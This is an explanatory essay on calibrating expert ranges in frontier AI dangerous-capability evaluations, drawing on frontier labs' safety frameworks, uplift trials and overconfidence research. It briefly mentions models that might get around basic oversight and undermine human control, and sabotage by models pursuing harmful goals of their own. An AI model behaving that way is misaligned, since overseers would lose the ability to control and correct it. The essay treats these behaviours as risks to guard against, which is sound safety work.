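# How far to stretch safety evaluators' ranges for dangerous AI capabilities

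## What an expert's range claims and how it can be checked

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new ones before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. In part of this testing, human red-teamers try to get dangerous help out of a model, and specialists in fields such as virology judge how useful that help is. Their judgments matter because several developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds. For instance, Anthropic treats its model Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that came with the model.

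Experts often answer such questions with a range and say how sure they are of it. Psychologists have long found these ranges too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, note that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. A decision-maker who receives a range therefore has to work out how much to widen it.

### The parts of a range

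Suppose someone asks a virologist what share of novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and the virologist answers, "Between 40% and 60%, and I'm 90% sure." The two values and the stated confidence make up an elicited range. By convention, the remaining 10% splits evenly between the two sides, so the virologist sees a 5% chance that the true share is below 40% (the 5% point) and a 5% chance that it is above 60% (the 95% point). The median, which might be 50% here, is the value that the virologist thinks the true share is equally likely to be above or below.

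The best guess need not be in the middle of the range. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) put the chance that a ransomware gang gets its code running on a small company's computers between 20% and 90%, with a best guess of 50%. The range extends 40 percentage points above that guess and 30 below it.

A range that contains the true value is a hit. If someone promises to arrive between 5:00 and 5:30 and arrives at 5:20, their range is a hit. The hit rate is the share of hits over many ranges, so an expert who gives twenty ranges, eleven of which contain the true value, has a hit rate of 55%. If those were 90% ranges, a calibrated expert would have had about eighteen hits. This shortfall is the kind of overconfidence that matters here. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call it overprecision, which means being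 more certain about a value than is justified. They distinguish it from overestimating one's own performance, as when a student expects five right answers on a quiz and gets three.

A range can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because it is centered in the wrong place. McKenzie and colleagues measure these errors separately, using the range's width and the distance from its midpoint to the truth. If a house sells for $525,000, an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 is centered near the price but slightly too narrow. An estimate of $300,000 to $340,000 is just as wide, but it is centered so far from the price that a modestly wider range would still miss it.

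The two faults call for different corrections. A stretch factor multiplies the distance from the central estimate to each end, so stretching the virologist's 40% to 60% by a factor of 2 around 50% gives 30% to 70%. A shift moves the central estimate without changing the range's width, so shifting the same range up 15 points gives 55% to 75%. To tell which correction an expert needs, an analyst has to look at where the misses fell, because the hit rate alone does not show this. If the truth landed above the range about as often as below it, stretching is the natural correction. If it nearly always landed above, the expert's estimates need to move up.

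Widening a range also makes it less useful. An estimate of $200,000 to $800,000 for the same house is a hit, but nobody could use it to decide on a bid, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that many people would still prefer the narrow estimate that just missed. An evaluator could likewise reach a perfect hit rate by giving ranges that cover every possible answer.

### What the 90% refers to

Once the house sells, its price either falls within the expert's range or doesn't, and neither outcome shows that 90% was the wrong confidence to state. Checking the 90% requires a fairly large collection of ranges, because even a perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten such ranges has about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the true value.

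An expert's track record still matters when judging a single range. If the expert's 90% ranges have contained the true value half the time on similar questions, a decision-maker has good reason to hold the next one with about 50% confidence. The aim of stretching it is to find a wider range that warrants 90% confidence.

The question must also make clear which single value the range is about. Ransomware gangs vary in skill, so their success rates differ a great deal, yet an expert might know the average rate quite closely. Murray and colleagues want experts' ranges to reflect uncertainty about the average, not variation between attacks. An expert who confuses the two may give a very wide range and still be overconfident about the average.

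### Uplift, sampling error and disagreement

Much of the argument over dangerous capabilities concerns uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The uplift was 38 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.53. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable.

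The uplift ratio depends heavily on how well people do without the model. If the top score is 100%, a group that averages 25% unaided can at most quadruple its score, so a ratio of 5 was impossible in that trial, however good the model was. Experts who give a range for the ratio need to know the unaided success rate, or at least state the one they are assuming.

Trials also produce ranges, which are easy to mistake for ranges elicited from experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models for eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it,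 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is very wide because only nine people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.18. But the width is calculated from the counts by a formula, and a larger trial would shrink it predictably. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That calculation requires more assumptions, but it also starts from data. The width of an elicited range depends on the expert's sense of how much he or she knows rather than on a formula, and the psychologists found that sense unreliable.

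The spread of opinion within a panel is different from a 90% range, because the scores don't show how sure each expert was. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, experts rated its help with catastrophic scenarios from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. If all three had given a 2, the spread would have been zero, but the panel could still have been badly wrong.

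### Three quantities an evaluator may have to judge

A developer can ask an expert three different questions in almost the same words: what the uplift trial will find, how much the model would help real attackers, and how capable a model has to be before serious harm becomes much more likely. The answer to the first is a trial result, the answer to the second is a real-world effect, and the answer to the third is what might be called a danger level.

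An expert can check a range for a trial result by writing it down before the trial starts. For example, an expert could have recorded a range before Hong and colleagues began work in June 2025 and compared it with the published ratio the following February. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions in this way before uplift studies on hacking. They expect this to be the least noisy check available to them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper on hacking, acknowledges that a trial can only measure models that already exist.

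The result of a small trial depends partly on chance, so even an expert who knew the true effect exactly would need a fairly wide range to predict it. Suppose the models in Hong and colleagues' trial had made no difference, and about 6.5% of each group could be expected to succeed. Chance alone would then have changed the measured ratio by roughly a factor of two or more, in either direction, in about one run out of three.

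The real-world effect is harder to measure. Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm when it does. A trial mostly provides evidence about the chance of success, and often about only one part of it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model a biological attack as a chain of stages whose chances multiply. In an invented example, a novice has a 20% chance of completing the planning stage, then 10% and 5% chances of completing two later, physical stages. If a model triples the planning chance to 60% and leaves the others unchanged, the chance of completing all three stages rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Both chances triple, but the planning chance rises by 40 percentage points and the overall chance by only 0.2. A planning trial also wouldn't show whether the model helps at the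 later stages or leads more people to try.

Anthropic conceded much of this in 2025, when it called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Checking a range against real events is no easier. Murray and colleagues point out that in computer crime, models and attack statistics change at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a given level of capability. In biology, the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk but provides little other evidence. Anterola and colleagues judged the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

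In these cases, analysts can check only whether estimates agree. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve of their probability estimates to review, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the expert objected to all three. For the ransomware step described earlier, the expert suggested 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%, while the team's genuine estimate had been 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%. The central values are close, but the ranges differ greatly in width, and there is no known answer to show which width was right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

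The danger level is the hardest of the three to determine, because no experiment measures it. Anthropic derived its ratio of 5 from an analysis of threats. Some developers give no number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that one framework sets its threshold at "material uplift" without defining the term. Even when a developer gives an exact figure, the danger level behind it is a matter of judgment. An expert can be right that a model falls below the written threshold even if that threshold is too high or too low.

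Evidence about hit rates comes from questions with known answers, so it applies directly to trial results but only by extrapolation to real-world effects and danger levels. Experts are probably no better calibrated on questions whose answers they never learn, and they may well be worse, but nobody has hit rates for such questions.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans an uplift trial with novices, which will divide the success rate with the model by the success rate without it. The developer's threshold is a ratio of 5, and unaided success is rare enough that the ratio could be well above that. Before the trial, a panel of biosecurity experts examines the model and agrees on a 90% range of 1.5 to 4 for the ratio the trial will find.

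Taken at face value, the panel's 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a ratio above 4 and a smaller chance of one above 5. On that basis, the developer could conclude that the model is very probably below the threshold and release it with ordinary safeguards. But the panel may be no better calibrated than most people who give such ranges, so the developer needs to know how much wider the range would have to be to justify 90% confidence, and whether its upper end would still be below 5.

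## How frontier safety frameworks treat thresholds and uncertainty

The developer in the running example has more to consider than the panel's range. If it offers its model in the European Union, it has legal duties concerning severe risks. Many leading developers follow a code of practice to meet these duties, and the code includes a rule about uncertainty. The developer probably also has its own safety framework, which sets out its capability thresholds and what it plans to do when a model reaches one. These documents leave much open about how certain an assessment has to be.

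### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission was due to start enforcing the obligations on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

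The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with dangerous capabilities. Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, but lets them choose the format. A developer may give a one-word score such as "moderate", a probability distribution, or a matrix. The matrix may pair "unlikely" with a high impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

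The probability spans in a risk matrix are usually boxes that someone drew in advance, say 1% to 5% and 5% to 20%, rather than ranges elicited from an assessor. An assessor who puts a risk in the lower box doesn't say whether they are 60% or 95% sure it belongs there, so nobody can later compare their confidence with how often they were right. A probability distribution is more useful because its 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% range that an analyst can check and stretch.

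Measure 1.1 requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They may give time ranges or probability distributions and draw on forecasts and surveys, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These are probably the easiest estimates in the Code to check, since the date eventually arrives. But the measure doesn't require a confidence level, so a developer that writes "between March and December 2027" could expect to be wrong 10% of the time or 50% of the time.

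Measure 4.1 contains the main rule on uncertainty. Developers must divide each of the main risks into measurable tiers, based at least on what models can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin between the assessed risk and the acceptable limit. The margin must account for possible changes in the risk, such as a model improving after the test, the chance that attackers get around the safeguards, and the limits of the assessment. The examples given for these limits are under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out the best the model can do, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

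Those two examples call for different corrections. Under-elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so the natural correction is to raise the estimate. Evaluators can use a record of past accuracy to decide whether to shift a range or stretch it, and by how much.

A developer may well need to both shift and stretch the panel's range. Suppose the panel's range of 1.5 to 4 for the uplift ratio has a central estimate of 2.5. Shifting the range up by 0.5 to allow for under-elicitation gives 2 to 4.5. Stretching the original range around the central estimate by an invented factor of 1.5 gives 1 to 4.75. Either correction alone leaves the upper end below the developer's threshold of 5, but applying both gives 1.5 to 5.25, which includes the threshold.

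The measure sets no minimum size for the margin and no method for calculating it. It gives past accuracy only as an example of what a developer might consider, so a developer could defend its margin on other grounds. But under Measure 7.2, its report to the Commission's AI Office must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including details of the margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A developer that knew its experts' hit rate could explain its margin more easily than one that had picked a round number.

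The margin can determine whether a model is released. Measure 4.2 allows developers to proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable. If they haven't, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, adding safeguards and assessing it again.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

A margin can be measured only from a precise threshold, and the companies mostly describe their thresholds for weapons in words. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic tried to quantify this help with a ratio of 5 in its 2025 threat analysis, but the current policy gives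 no ratio or percentage for "significantly".

The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic adds in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars, that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. None of these figures measures how much help is too much. But the 2023 baseline matters when eliciting a range, because experts will see less uplift if they compare a new model with last year's models than if they compare it with those of 2023.

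Anthropic uses numbers in its threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of 5. The company would also consider the threshold met if AI progress ran at double its earlier rate and automation was plausibly a major reason.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years would give an 81-fold scaleup, so a developer would have to achieve that in one year to double the rate. An 18-fold scaleup would amount to only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress. An expert's range of 20-fold to 100-fold converts to about 1.4 to 2.1 years of ordinary progress,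 which is narrower than it seems when 'expressed as multiples, and the threshold is 2 years.

Even this threshold depends on judgment. The new rate has to be double what Anthropic would have expected, and also double the fastest rate it had seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Someone then has to decide whether automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly caused much of the increase. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. It acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to put into measurable terms.

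Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets thresholds similar to Anthropic's but without the numbers. One of its thresholds for AI research is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", where Anthropic uses a doubling. Another is a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at "approximately comparable" cost, where Anthropic uses a factor of 5. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is uplift to people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is the harm from an attack multiplied by its probability. An expert could estimate a range for it, but Google gives no figure to compare that range with.

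OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, defines two levels of dangerous capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets European and Californian rules, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. According to an online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the second version didn't describe capability tests in detail and didn't yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities.

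Widening a range can't settle a disagreement about what a verbal threshold means. Two biosecurity experts could both accept a range of 1.5 to 4 for the uplift ratio and still disagree about whether a ratio of 4 is "significant" help. Someone has to turn the words into a number before the range can inform the decision, as the developer in the running example did by setting its threshold at a ratio of 5.

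### Buffers and early warnings

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a fixed buffer, a sixfold gap in scale between current models and a capability threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced this requirement with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance. In its account of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests in one area had not been built to establish the gap and that it couldn't predict the gap confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal at the time but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

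The buffer was hard to use because it was set in terms of scale, and nobody knows well how much uplift rises with scale. A sixfold increase in scale is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling raised the uplift ratio by 0.5, the whole buffer would add about 1.3, moving the upper end of the panel's range from 4 to 5.3. If each doubling raised the ratio by only 0.1, the upper end would reach about 4.3. Unlike a stretch factor, the buffer also makes no allowance for an error in the starting estimate.

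Google still has what it calls a safety buffer, but the buffer has no fixed size. For each of its main thresholds, the company sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to warn staff if a model might reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. Google may base these alerts on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to the main threshold, consulting internal and outside experts as needed, then draw up a response plan. If progress is so fast that the buffer no longer seems adequate, Google may test more often or adjust the alert.

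An alert based on expert assessments can come too late if the experts are overconfident. Suppose they are 95% sure that the next model will gain no more than a certain amount, and Google places the alert that far below the main threshold. If gains exceed that amount one time in four, models will cross the threshold without warning much more often than intended.

Google may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold. This is reasonable because the alert is designed to go off early. But the judgment that the model is still far from the main threshold relies on the same sort of assessment whose accuracy is in doubt. A forecast written before the test and compared with the result would help show whether Google moved the alert because it had learned something or because the alert had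 become inconvenient.

In April 2026 Google added another set of lower thresholds, which it calls tracked capability levels. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Unlike an alert, a tracked level has its own requirements for safeguards, so a model that falls short of the main threshold may still need some protection. That makes a small error near the main threshold less serious, but Google still has to decide whether a model has reached each threshold. If it judges that a model has reached none of them, it treats the risk as acceptable.

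### When a developer cannot rule out a capability

In August 2026, OpenAI had to act before it knew whether Astra, a model still in development, had crossed the threshold for Critical ability in cybersecurity. Under the company's framework, a model has this ability if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

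*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that by August 18 OpenAI was applying its strictest security controls to work with Astra because the model "may" be Critical. A significant number of training and testing jobs remained on hold until they could meet the new standard. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that further tests had led OpenAI to believe that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections.

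OpenAI's caution proved justified in this case and gave the company twenty-five days to prepare. But one case can't show how often such warnings are right. To find out, someone would have to collect many "cannot rule out" findings and check how many of the models turned out to have the capability.

The standard determines whether widening a range can weaken protection. Suppose that, for a different model, experts give an uplift ratio of 5.5 to 9, with a central estimate of 7. If the developer needed stronger safeguards only once it had shown that the ratio was above 5, this range would be enough to require them. Stretched by a factor of 1.5, the range becomes 4.75 to 10, and the developer could say it had not shown that the ratio was above 5, so admitting more uncertainty would weaken protection. If the developer must instead rule out a ratio above 5, it needs the safeguards with either range,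 and widening a range can never remove that requirement.

Nobody can rule out anything completely, though. Even the panel's original range leaves a small chance of a ratio above 5. One developer might treat such a ratio as ruled out, while another might want the chance to be below one in a thousand, which the two ends of the range can't establish. OpenAI's August 7 announcement gives no probability below which a capability would count as ruled out. The right cutoff depends partly on how harmful a mistake in each direction would be.

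Google uses the same standard for one of its tracked levels. A model reaches that level when it is so good at understanding its own situation and getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Uncertainty about that risk is therefore enough for a model to reach the level. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally.

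Anthropic has made one precaution depend less on whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in its policy, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway. This approach makes sense for precautions that are easy enough to take every time. Holding back a finished model is a much greater burden, and for that decision the developer still needs to know how much to trust the assessment.

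### How expert judgment reaches the record

Expert judgment informs these decisions, but often in forms that are hard to score afterward. Experts rated the usefulness of Claude Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, but no later event could show that a 3 should have been a 2. Uplift trials, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, measure an outcome but don't record how well anyone predicted it. The Astra announcement mentions expert assessments alongside test results but doesn't include how sure the experts were.

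A verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold is either right or wrong, so an analyst could build a track record from findings such as Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.6. But the analyst can use past errors to decide how much to widen the next range only if the next model is a similar advance on the last. If models have improved gradually and experts have been off by a little each time, the resulting stretch factor will be too small for a sudden jump in capability.

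Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google's rules for assessing models require experts to attach a confidence level to their estimates or include a method for widening a range. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also plans to use experts' estimates when judging how much risk remains after safeguards, so overconfidence could affect that judgment too.

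Anthropic comes closer to keeping a record. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must look back at changes to its safeguards, certain decisions to use new models internally, and goals it failed to meet. It isn't required to compare earlier capability estimates with later results. Outside reviewers may criticize the reasoning and say where they disagree, but the policy requires outside review only in certain cases, such as when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

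OpenAI wants to make its documentation more rigorous. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that aviation and nuclear power rely on, as something the company is still working toward. For now, a developer that wants to base its European safety margin on historical accuracy will probably have to start its own record of forecasts or borrow hit rates from fields where experts have answered many questions with known answers.

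## How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Since the 1960s, researchers have measured how often people's ranges contain the truth, studying students, business managers, currency forecasters, auditors and meteorologists. Most of these hit rates are far below the stated confidence, but a few are close to it. A developer that applies one of these rates to its own experts needs to know which group those experts resemble.

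### Students and general knowledge

Alpert and Raiffa (1969), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked Harvard business students to estimate unknown quantities, such as the share of their classmates who preferred bourbon to Scotch. The students' 98% ranges contained the true value about 58% of the time, and their 50% ranges about a third of the time. Alpert and Raiffa then showed two groups how badly they had done on ten questions, urged them to widen their ranges, and gave them ten more questions. These groups' 98% ranges had contained the true value 61% of the time in the first round, and this rose to 77% in the second, still well short of 98%.

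Soll and Klayman (2004), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, looked at two reasons for low hit rates. One is inconsistency. Suppose a person's 90% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. If the person's errors follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges will have a hit rate of 59% and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. The wide ranges can't make up for the narrow ones because widening a 90% range can raise its hit rate by at most 10 percentage points.

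Soll and Klayman showed that inconsistency can produce overconfidence, but they found that the main cause was ranges too narrow for how much people knew. Some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that narrow would contain the truth about half the time, which is roughly what most studies find.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) found a much larger widening factor. They asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and on average 43% of a person's ranges contained the true answer. To reach 95%, each person would have had to widen every range by a factor of at least 5, and the median factor was 17. If someone puts the US population at 200 to 260 million, a factor of 5 gives 80 to 380 million, and a factor of 17 takes the lower end below zero.

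The factors are large because a few answers were far off. A 95% hit rate on 42 questions allows only two misses, so each person's factor depends on roughly their third-worst answer. In this group, 5.5% of the true values were more than ten range-widths from the middle of the range, so a range would have to grow more than twentyfold to include them. A decision-maker who wants to cover nearly every miss therefore needs a much larger stretch factor than one who wants to cover most of them.

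Very large misses also occur in the physical sciences. *Not Normal*, a paper on scientific measurement, found that even in the best frontier research, measurements miss by many times their stated uncertainty much more often than a bell curve implies. A reader quotes this finding in a comment on the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025).

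### Experts in their own fields

Most people expect experts to do better than this. To test that expectation, McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals 40 questions. Half were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group were the experts on one subject and the novices on the other. This kept differences in age or education between the groups from distorting the comparison.

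On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts knew more, and the middles of their ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which offset about all of the benefit. On questions that asked for a quantity, the experts' ranges were better centered but no narrower, and they had a modest advantage, 43% to 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the experts did better here because the students struggled to give wide enough ranges for IT figures in the billions.

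The researchers then described the percentage questions to 136 other students and asked them to predict the results. The students expected a hit rate of 48% from novices, which was close, and 75% from experts, which was much too high. Decision-makers who expect an expert's range to be much more reliable than anyone else's may well be making the same mistake.

The experts in this experiment knew the field but didn't make such estimates for a living. Biosecurity experts asked for an uplift ratio are probably in a similar position, since few will have estimated many such ratios before.

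Regular practice doesn't always help. Russo and Schoemaker asked managers in industries such as banking and petroleum for 90% ranges on questions from their own fields, and the ranges contained the right answer 38% to 58% of the time, depending on the group. They also described a leading American manufacturer that planned a factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet the demand. Önkal and colleagues compared professional currency forecasters with well-informed amateurs on exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The professionals made better point forecasts, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time.

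Auditors did much better when Tomassini and colleagues asked them about the balances in financial statements. Their 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. But the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so it is hard to tell how much their experience as auditors helped.

Weather forecasters may have the best record. Murphy and Winkler collected two sets of forecasters' 75% ranges for temperatures, and 73% of the ranges in one set and 79% in the other contained the actual temperature. Forecasters predict the same few quantities day after day and soon learn whether they were right. But feedback alone may not be enough to make ranges accurate. In a study by Pratt, an expert predicted attendance at two local movie theaters for more than a year and learned the results along the way. The expert's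 50% ranges contained the truth 37% of the time and showed signs of improvement only in the first few days.

| Study | Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | Business students, before training | 98% | 58% |
| Yaniv and Foster | 43 people, general knowledge | 95% | 43% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Students and IT professionals, own field | 90% | 43–44% |
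| McKenzie and colleagues | The same people, other field | 90% | 36–41% |
| Russo and Schoemaker | Managers, own industry | 90% | 38–58% |
| Önkal and colleagues | Currency forecasters and amateurs | 90% | 40–56% |
| Tomassini and colleagues | Auditors, after training | 98% | 93% |
| Murphy and Winkler | Weather forecasters | 75% | 73% and 79% |

### Why ranges come out too narrow

Yaniv and Foster think that people narrow their ranges because listeners want informative answers. In an earlier experiment, they told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, 140 to 150 or 50 to 300. Nine out of ten preferred the first, although only the second contains the right number. Experts also get credit for a precise estimate immediately, while an error in it may not be discovered until much later. If a developer never runs the uplift trial, the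 error may never be discovered.

Their 1997 experiments support this explanation. One group gave 95% ranges, a second gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, and a third chose whatever precision felt comfortable, as if answering a friend. The ranges were about equally wide in all three groups, so asking for 95% confidence seems to have made little difference.

People still gave wider ranges on the questions where they made larger errors, with an average correlation of 0.76 in the 95% group. If evaluators behave the same way, they will tend to give their widest ranges on the questions they know least about. That is a reason to multiply the widths of an expert's ranges by a common factor rather than add the same amount to each, because multiplying preserves their relative widths.

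Another explanation is that people rely on the few considerations that come to mind. Suppose an expert recalls four comparable cases and gives the lowest and highest as a range. If the new case is drawn from the same population, it has only a 60% chance of falling between them. The expert would have to recall nineteen cases to raise the chance to 90%.

Poor recall can't fully explain why people's ranges are too narrow, because they give narrow ranges even with the data in front of them. In a 1973 experiment by Brown, participants estimated quantities such as a future consumer price index and saw years of past figures with each question. Their 98% ranges missed 42% of the answers. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest figure shown would have contained the answer.

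People also fail to allow for their uncertainty about where a distribution's center lies, according to *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023). Soll, Palley and colleagues asked questions such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. A good answer allows for both the differences between workers and the chance that the person answering is wrong about the typical commute. In three experiments, people's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, so they had judged the differences between individuals fairly well but hadn't widened their distributions enough to allow for their own ignorance.

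Leaving out uncertainty about the average can make a range too narrow. If commutes vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a person's estimate of the average is typically off by about as much, a 90% range that allows only for the variation will contain about 76% of commutes. An expert predicting the result of a small uplift trial could make the same error by allowing correctly for chance but not for the possibility that the true effect is far from their best guess. Soll and colleagues found that people were aware of how little they knew but didn't know how to turn that awareness into a wider distribution.

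### Whether people are as overconfident as they look

Hit rates depend on how the researcher asks, so a hit rate of 40% on 90% ranges doesn't necessarily mean that people were 90% sure of them. Soll and Klayman found a hit rate of 39% when they asked for both ends of an 80% range at once, and 57% when they asked for each end in a separate question. They also note that people show much less overconfidence when they choose between two possible answers.

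Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found an even larger difference. Participants who gave the ends of 98% ranges missed 34% of the answers. Others gave probabilities for particular values, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people, and the 98% ranges implied by those probabilities missed only 5%. But each group had just seven to nine people, and the values in the questions may have given participants clues to the answers.

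Researchers may also make people look more overconfident by picking hard questions. Oskamp asked psychologists and students to judge from personality tests whether hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. The judges were overconfident overall, but on the easy cases they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. With more easy cases, they would have looked less overconfident overall. This objection is weaker for ranges, which are rarely too wide even on easier questions. It also gives safety evaluators little reassurance, because most of their questions are hard.

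Some experiments even find people's distributions too wide. Nisbett and Kunda asked students to estimate how their classmates' opinions and habits varied, and the estimates had a standard deviation about 10% larger than the real one. Moore, Carter and Yang found the same tendency with a device that drops balls through rows of pegs, yet people's ranges still contained the outcome too rarely. Soll and colleagues explain that both results can be true because a person who is unsure where the balls will pile up needs a distribution wider than the real one, and people widened theirs by too little.

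Two philosophers argue that low hit rates may not reflect overconfidence at all. They start from Yaniv and Foster's idea that people trade accuracy for informativeness. When people are asked what range the population of the United Kingdom falls in, "60 to 80 million" rules out more possibilities than "50 to 100 million", so they have a reason to give the narrower range. They don't have that reason when asked which number they are 95% sure the population exceeds, because "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million". On this view, people with perfectly calibrated beliefs can still give narrow ranges, because the ranges are really guesses. The philosophers simulated such people and found that even a modest preference for informative answers produced very low hit rates.

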